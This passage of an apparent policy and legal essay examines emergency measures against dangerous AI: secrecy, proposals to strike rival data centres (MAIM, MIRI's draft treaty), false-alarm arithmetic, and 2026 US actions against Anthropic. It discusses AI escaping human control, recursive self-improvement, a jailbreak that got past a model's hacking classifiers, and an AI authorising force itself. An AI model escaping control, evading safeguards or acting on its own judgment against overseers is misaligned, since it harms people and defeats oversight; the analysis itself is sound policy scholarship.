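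The historical argument for classification is also weak. Mark and Scher suggest that atomic secrecy may have helped, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and no terrorist group is known to have one. But nine states have nuclear weapons despite the secrecy, and the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium better explains why terrorists have failed to acquire them. If chips limit AI development in the same way, controlling them is a milder alternative that doesn't restrict what anyone can say.

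A government could avoid most of this constitutional trouble by employing the researchers. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. Scientists who joined a government project would sign similar promises. Such a project would therefore be easier to defend in court than a law silencing independent scientists, but it would concentrate much more power in the government.

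### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. Anyone who steals them has a finished model, while honest outsiders can test the model through its owner's servers without a copy. Keeping algorithms secret is less useful, since other laboratories may find the same method, as Joliot expected other physicists to do in 1939. Hiding safety test results does the most damage to outside checks, because legislators, judges and the public need them to decide whether an emergency measure is justified.

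American physicists' silence about carbon in 1940 is a poor guide to secrecy about AI. Leaving an enemy's mistake uncorrected helps when the enemy is building a bomb. But if the danger is an AI that escapes its makers' control, a rival's uncorrected mistake could kill everyone, including the people who kept the secret. A government that takes this danger seriously should want its rivals to know how to make AI safe, even while it hides how to make AI more powerful. But many research results make AI both safer and more powerful. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful to an army.

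Secrecy is also hard to challenge in court. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence would reveal more secrets, so judges seldom rule on whether the information should have been secret. Confidential reporting, as under the 2023 order, is better than complete secrecy because at least one body outside the company sees the test results. But if the government is building the AI, reporting to a government department adds little independence. Congress could send in its own inspectors with security clearances, as it does to oversee the intelligence agencies. They would still rely on the project's staff to show them the right evidence, and they could not lawfully tell the public if the project's leaders ignored a warning.

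## Proposals to stop rival AI projects by force, 2023 to 2026

### The *TIME* article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for far too little. In a *TIME* article a week later, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should track every AI chip sold, and that countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it built a large cluster of chips. He added that nuclear-armed governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

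Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes on laboratories or encouraging individuals to attack them. He denied both and said he meant a treaty that states would enforce with conventional weapons. He thought they should enforce it even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He had mentioned airstrikes, he argued, because every law ultimately rests on force, and a writer who recommends a law should acknowledge the force it may require.

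That answers the charge of encouraging vigilantes, but an attack on a nuclear power is dangerous whatever weapons the attacker uses. As with the pivotal act, whether the attack is justified depends on how likely extinction is. If an airstrike carried a 5 percent risk of a war that would kill 1 billion people, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points to save more lives than it would take on average. In Yudkowsky's view, one large training run could easily carry that much risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent and expects 50 such runs would assign each run an average risk of only 0.1 percentage points.

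### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The airstrike Yudkowsky proposed was meant to enforce an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that governments would attack each other's AI projects even without an agreement, and that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards.

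The theory goes roughly like this:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons good enough to dominate all the others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces.
2. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
3. Its rivals will see this coming, because they spy on one another's AI projects.
4. They can do something about it, because frontier training needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage.
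5. They will therefore sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, covertly at first and by open attack if that fails.
6. Expecting this, no government will make such a bid.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states will feel driven to sabotage rival AI projects, whatever anyone advises. To make this less chaotic, it recommends that governments discuss which developments would provoke them, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and let each other verify what their data centres are doing.

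MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under MAD, neither side had a reason to strike first because the other could retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming open war. The history of nuclear weapons also fits the analogy poorly. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in Time by the same three strategists, notes that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to stable deterrence, but this happened because the United States let the Soviet Union finish its bomb. A MAIM policy in 1948 would have meant the preventive attack that Truman's advisers rejected.

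Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD is mainly for teaching, and that their case rests on the special features of AI. They may be right that superintelligence would allow no stalemate, because the first country to get it could disarm the others. If so, the nuclear peace is no evidence for MAIM. They prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They published that comparison in September 2025, and those efforts led to a second war five months later.

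### Replies from RAND and others

RAND, a Californian research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published an early reply by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country whose project is sabotaged is left without superintelligence, just as it would be if it had given the project up. If losing the project is the worst penalty, a determined government may as well try, since it might succeed.

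Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still help. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less provocative methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps". This argument is plausible for a half-hearted competitor, but for a determined one it depends on what rivals would do after sabotage failed, which is presumably to go to war.

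A deterrent threat also has to make clear what the other side should avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that this is a matter of degree. A company can hand over a little more of the work each month without any single month giving its rivals an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague line can still deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. But a government knows when it is attacking another country's power grid, while it could cross a vague line about AI research by accident, just by doing ordinary work faster.

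Analysts also disagreed about how fast AI could improve itself. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that recursive self-improvement might take days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja expected it to take months to years. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that the United States or China would get far enough ahead, since their developers seemed only months apart. Delaney noted that the theory requires AI to improve at a moderate pace. If it improves too fast, rivals will not notice in time, and if it improves slowly, they can keep up without attacking.

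Detection may be the hardest problem. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits, argues that spies can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for roughly this reason. Washington could just as easily see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence. Espionage would also let each side steal the other's methods, so a country that caught a spy could not tell whether the spy had come to monitor its work or to copy it.

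Governments are more tempted to strike first when they can't reliably detect a rival's progress. Each has to wonder whether the other thinks it is close to a breakthrough, and whether to attack first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them.

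Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. That advice is difficult to follow, because a data centre that a hostile state can easily get into is also easier for everyone else to steal from. Stolen model weights could reach the terrorists their strategy is meant to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest defence is that most of these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. This is partly right, since a government could already attack a foreign laboratory. But they also want international norms to become more tolerant of such attacks, and a state with poor evidence would find it easier to act if everyone had already agreed that sabotage was legitimate.

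Delaney puts numbers on the theory. He imagines that the United States leads and China is behind, and gives these probabilities:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence: 70 percent.
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: 60 percent.
- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

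Multiplying them gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works. The same figures imply a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but on his numbers that outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the threat restraining the United States.

Under the necessity test, a government would have to consider milder alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch developments closely, avoid falling far behind, and above all make their own societies harder to harm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience without restricting the pace of AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with nobody gaining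 sudden dominance. If he is right, these measures would remove most of the reason for rivals to strike each other. They would help much less against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, since backup power stations and better cybersecurity might not stop it.

### Article XII of the draft treaty

MIRI worries more about loss of control than about rivalry. In 2025 it published a draft treaty and then a fuller version with notes, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, restrict research that might lead to superintelligence, and monitor every large cluster of AI chips. Article XII covers the use of force, which the drafters call "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attack.

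They base the article on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They reason that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because the danger from superintelligence is so large and fast. They leave out the Charter's condition that an armed attack occur.

A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, in violation of the treaty's main restrictions. Self-defence law requires an imminent attack, but under the treaty it is enough that someone is about to start the prohibited work. A member would be allowed to act against a laboratory that planned to begin a ten-year superintelligence research programme within days. It could also be allowed to act against one that had only hidden a cluster of chips, if there were credible evidence that the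 laboratory meant to use them to build superintelligence.

The last-resort rule has a large exception. Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, but only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafters justified the whole article by the speed of the threat, so a government that accepted their reasoning would probably consider every case time-sensitive.

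Members also do not have to wait for an inspection before they attack. The agreement provides for "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours. These need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and no member has to accept more than 20 a year unless the Council changes the limit. A single member can launch a strike without asking anyone, so bombing a suspected data centre would be procedurally easier than inspecting it. The agreement sets deadlines of 36 hours for acknowledging a complaint and five days for explaining. The drafters hope that members will wait for a ruling before they attack, but the agreement does not require them to.

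Other parts are more careful, requiring that the action be necessary and proportionate and barring the attacker from using it to annex land, change a regime or take resources. The attacker must publish a statement, at the start or "as soon as security permits", giving the target, the reason and the conditions for ending the attack. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The 2002 Bush strategy contained no comparable list, and the wars with Iran might have been shorter if Washington had committed to one.

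The protection for civilians is poor. Members must minimise harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Under the law of war, an attacker must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, even when the mission requires the attack.

Members also promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that follow the rules. A government under attack would have to decide within hours whether the attack had followed them, and it would have a strong incentive to conclude that it hadn't.

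The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions, demand that the attacker give up AI hardware, or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. Any member may also complain that another has misused the article. But if the Council needed consensus for these findings, as it does for inspections and amendments, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, just as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto resolutions against themselves.

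The fuller agreement changes the first draft very little, and mostly for the worse. It drops the Council's duty to report its review to a conference of all the members. It also replaces "shall" with the present tense, so that members "minimize" harm where they previously "shall minimize" it. This change occurs throughout the text, so it is probably a matter of style, although a lawyer defending a careless attack might argue otherwise.

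The notes explain why the drafters wrote so openly about force, which treaties often leave unmentioned. The drafters believe that a clear threat deters better and that rules can limit the use of force only if the text mentions it. This is good reasoning, and close to what Yudkowsky argued in 2023. The conference paper based on the same agreement is vaguer. In its main text, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write of diplomacy and sanctions, after which countries "could escalate to other means at their disposal". Readers who skip the appendix might not realise that these means include airstrikes.

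The precedents that the notes list for Article XII are UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The notes also cite the Security Council's power to authorise force. These examples show that governments do such things, but not that they have a right to. The Council approved the sanctions, but many lawyers thought the 2025 strikes were illegal. The list omits the raid on Osirak, which the Council unanimously condemned.

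### Testing a strike on a training run

Suppose Country B has not joined the agreement and is four months from finishing a very large training run. Satellites show a huge new data centre. An informant reports that the company wants the model to take over its own research, while B's government talks about better medicines. Country A fears the model will either escape control or give B an unbeatable army, and considers bombing the site.

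Webster's *Caroline* formula rules this out. With four months left, the need is not instant. A has time to deliberate and a choice of means, such as offering B a deal, demanding an inspection or cutting off B's chip supply.

Daniel Bethlehem's looser test from 2012 gives A more to work with.

| Factor | What A could argue | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | The model will be ready in four months and could be dangerous at once | The end of training is not the start of an attack |
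| Probability of an attack | Many experts take the danger seriously | Nobody can measure it, and B has shown no wish to attack |
| Pattern of continuing armed activity | B has attacked A before, if that is true | Earlier AI models are not armed activity |
| Likely scale of the harm | Everyone might die | None, if the fear is well founded |
| Other chances to act with less harm | There may be none once B has copied the finished model | A has four months to try milder measures |

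A has a very strong case on the scale of the possible harm and a reasonable one on whether it would have later opportunities to act. It has very little evidence that an attack is probable, and usually none of continuing armed activity. Even if A relied on scale alone, as the advocates of war did over Iraq, it would still lack the reasonable and objective basis that Bethlehem required for thinking an attack imminent.

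This would change if A also intercepted an order to use the finished model to disable A's defences on the day training ended. A would then know who meant to attack, with what and when. If the milder measures had failed, A would have a serious last-window case, because it might be unable to resist once the run ended.

### Building a system, losing control of it, and staying outside a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", and building something has never counted as one. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled in Nicaragua v. United States that international law limits a country's armaments only where that country has accepted a limit. The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s frightened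 Soviet leaders, but it was not an armed attack.

If B *used* the system to shut down hospitals and crash aircraft in A, most lawyers would probably accept that this was an armed attack, even though it was carried out with software. They would judge it by its effects, as they would a bombing.

If the danger is that B's engineers will lose control of a system, there is no attacker. Once the system had escaped, A might argue that it could act inside B because B was unable to stop the system. The United States has made a similar argument about armed groups in weak states, and many governments reject it. But the people who fear superintelligence most think it would be too late to act after an escape.

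International law has a separate plea, called necessity, for dangers that nobody intends. A state that pleads necessity argues that it broke an obligation because nothing else would protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking a huge amount of oil. After attempts to salvage the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission, a UN body, later cited the bombing as an example of necessity.

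Lawyers generally deny that necessity can excuse an attack on another country's territory, and the plea has its own requirement that the danger be imminent. It seems promising because a rogue AI is more like an oil slick than an invading army, and Britain bombed the wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967 to burn off its oil. But that ship was abandoned on the open sea, and oil was already coming ashore.

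*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* offers a better legal argument for cases where the danger is an accident. It argues that the precautionary principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction, even though nobody can establish the probability. The principle's exact content is disputed, so a court might not agree. If it did, state A could accuse state B of breaking the law by letting a reckless project continue. State A could then suspend trade privileges or seek a ruling, but the law on responding to such breaches does not allow force.

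Article XII is also written to cover countries that never signed. It applies to activity "in violation of" the treaty, but under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent, so they can't violate it. The UN Charter also overrides any conflicting agreement between its members, so two governments cannot give each other permission to bomb a third. Article XII might protect an attacker from objections by its treaty partners, but it would give the attacker no new right against the country it attacked.

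The coalition's one lawful way to use force against an outsider would be through the Security Council. If Britain, France and Russia did not use their vetoes, the Council could authorise a strike that Article 51 would not permit. The drafters mention an appeal to the Council only as one of several things to try first. They could have required its approval for any attack on a non-member. That would let Russia protect or run a rogue project, but it would also stop a frightened government from acting on its own judgment.

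### A machine that forecasts the attack

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard, two lawyers at the University of Buckingham, also propose loosening the imminence requirement, but they treat AI as the forecaster of a threat instead of the target of force. They argue that the law should let an advanced military AI authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent, although they accept that the law does not generally allow this now.

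The necessity test allows force only as a last resort, and Grimal and Pollard's reasoning depends on when the test is applied. Suppose an AI predicts in 2021 that an attack will come in 2029. On the usual view, force in 2021 cannot be a last resort, because eight years remain for other measures. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the AI could work out every move between the two dates, as a chess engine does, and find that force would be the only option left by 2029. It could then apply the test as if it were already 2029. It would also calculate the consequences of each possible war, and could use force early if doing so would cause less harm.

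This argument would be strong if such forecasts were nearly certain, since a government that knew the future would not need an imminence rule. But an AI forecasting a war has to guess at weapons that nobody has built and at decisions by leaders who may not yet hold office, whereas a chess engine has the whole board and fixed rules to work with. Programmers can test a chess engine over millions of games, but they would have to wait eight years to check a forecast of an attack eight years away. If the AI ordered a strike, nobody would ever learn whether the attack would have come. A rival with a similar machine could also predict the early strike and move first.

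### False alarms

A government that wants to stop dangerous AI projects has to find them among many harmless ones. Suppose it suspects 100 projects, of which 2 are really dangerous. Its intelligence service detects 90 percent of dangerous projects and raises a false alarm about 5 percent of harmless ones, which would be impressive for a problem like this. On average it gets these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
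|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless projects | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| Total | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

Only 1.8 of the 6.7 alarms (about 27 percent) are true. If a government bombed every project that set off an alarm, it would hit nearly three harmless projects for each dangerous one. Harmless projects are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are dangerous projects.

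Someone who believes that one missed project would end humanity may still accept five mistaken airstrikes as terrible but far less bad than extinction. But a strike could also start a nuclear war. If that risk were 2 percent for each of seven strikes, the chance of at least one war would be about 13 percent.

A second check would make the alarms much more reliable. Suppose inspectors visit every site that set off an alarm, and they are exactly as accurate as the intelligence service but make their mistakes independently. On average they would confirm 1.62 dangerous projects and 0.245 harmless ones, so about 87 percent of the confirmed alarms would be true. The drawback is that the government would miss 0.38 dangerous projects on average instead of 0.2. It could reduce this drawback by requiring a suspect site to switch off its chips until the inspectors were satisfied, as MIRI's agreement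 does when monitors cannot tell what a site is doing. If the inspectors relied on the same informant or satellite pictures as the intelligence service, they would mostly repeat its mistakes, and the gain in reliability would disappear.

The real figures could be much better or worse than these. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no intelligence service can test its ability to detect one on known cases. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs, even for developers examining their own models, and a foreign spy would have to recognise the same signs from outside.

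### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, drones struck three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on March 5.

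The attacks were part of an ordinary war, and neither side was trying to prevent dangerous AI. Iran said that the Amazon sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, but neither UNIDIR nor Moffet and Travers found public evidence of this. The attacks are still evidence of how bombing a data centre affects civilians.

Banks in the Emirates reported outages, and Amazon told its customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. The full damage remains unclear. Moffet and Travers point out that hospitals, transport systems, desalination plants and aid agencies trying to help the victims may depend on the same computers. An accidental fire at a data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took over 3.6 million web pages offline. An attacker can't limit a bomb's damage to one customer, because one building holds many customers' data.

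Amazon's advice to its customers also suggests that destroying a building may not end the work inside it. A company with copies of its model elsewhere could restart if it had enough other chips. The attack would then have delayed the company by some months and given it a good reason to hide.

Attacking a site used only for training would do less harm, since no hospital would depend on it. This is one reason supporters of MAIM want governments to build such data centres far from cities. But companies often use the same chips to train new models and to run old ones for the public, and they can switch between the two within hours. A site chosen as a target in January might be serving a different mix of customers when it is attacked in March.

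Even a remote training site with no other customers might not be a lawful target. Under the law of war, an attacker may bomb a building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes, but say they lack the information to judge the strikes on Tehran. A laboratory that trains models for an army could meet the legal test. A private laboratory that is dangerous only because it might lose control of its system contributes nothing to military action, so the law would treat it as a civilian building and its engineers as civilians.

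## US government orders against AI companies in 2026

A government that wants to stop an AI project on its own territory can send the company an order. The Trump administration sent Anthropic two different kinds of order in 2026, and only the second had much to do with catastrophe. In February and March, the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over what the military could do with its models. In June, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market because of what hackers might do with them.

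### The Pentagon dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could find out about Americans.

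The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. On February 24, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would name the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

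Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court's order, noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Hegseth never used the Act, so no court has decided whether he could have. It is doubtful that the government's power to have its orders filled first also lets it rewrite the terms on which a company sells. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model, because the restrictions existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

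A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the label and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. The formal paperwork came on March 3 and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

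The Pentagon wanted Claude with fewer limits, and the warnings about unsafe AI came from the company. Nobody in the dispute was trying to keep a dangerous model out of use. The case is still relevant to emergency powers because officials claimed a danger to national security and skipped the usual procedure, and two courts then had to decide how much to believe them.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She held that the first statute, passed in 2010, was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disputes over contract terms. The statute also requires officials to find that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the record did not show which ones they had considered. She concluded that the officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them.

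Lin's findings about notice are the most useful for judging other emergencies. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the company has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government's lawyers eventually stopped defending the claim. Lin thought Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if officials had told it about their concerns first. She accepted that a government may act first and hear objections later in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money, but the Pentagon had shown no such urgency.

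The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way under the second statute, a 2018 purchasing law. In April it refused to suspend the label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, in an opinion Rao joined, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon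 thought necessary, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The black-box worry is reasonable, but the government conceded in California that it applies to every company's models, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes a better argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it hardly justifies treating the company as a potential saboteur.

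The two rulings concern different statutes, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems despite its loss in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

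### Claude Mythos and the June 2 order

On April 7, with both lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Attackers could use the same ability, since breaking into a system also begins with finding a flaw. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use Mythos. Later that month the National Security Agency was reportedly using it, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, officially considered Anthropic a security risk.

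Mythos also changed the White House's position on AI rules. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) mentions reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures had called him to object.

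He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to set up a review with roughly these steps:

1. The government tests how well a model can hack, using a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
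3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early.

Developers could decline to take part. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

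This disclaimer prevents officials from citing the section as authority for a licensing system, but it does not stop them from using powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The June 12 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It made Fable 5 available to the public and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers check Fable users' requests and block any that look like hacking, along with many that are probably harmless.

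Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On the evening of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the is-informed letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times, quotes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any other country or to give access to a foreign national anywhere. The requirement would last "until further notice", and the company faced civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Lutnick gave no reason, although he cited rules about civilian technology that a hostile military's intelligence services might use.

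The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

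The department did not publish the letter or explain it at the time. The fullest account of the government's case came from Sacks, who was no longer in his post. In Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By that account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon".

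Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that unlocked its hacking abilities broadly. The company admitted that somebody would probably find such a method eventually, as with every model on the market. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release anything.

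These accounts also differ on how much notice the company had. If Anthropic had refused a clear request to fix the problem, the letter was not the government's first step. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its June posts. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had shown the company their evidence and let it respond, and whether unrestricted models had the same ability (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

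Anthropic published an answer to the last question on June 30. It reported that three other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had found the same flaws as Fable. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but anyone with access to the Amazon report and the other models could repeat the tests.

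### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he listed those partners in an annex to the letter. Fable 5 remained blocked.

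Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless programming requests. It had also made several promises:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security;
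- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

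### Is an answer an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto types a question to Fable, and the model produces the answer on a computer in the United States and sends it back. If Anthropic exports nothing by doing this, the Commerce Department has no power over the exchange.

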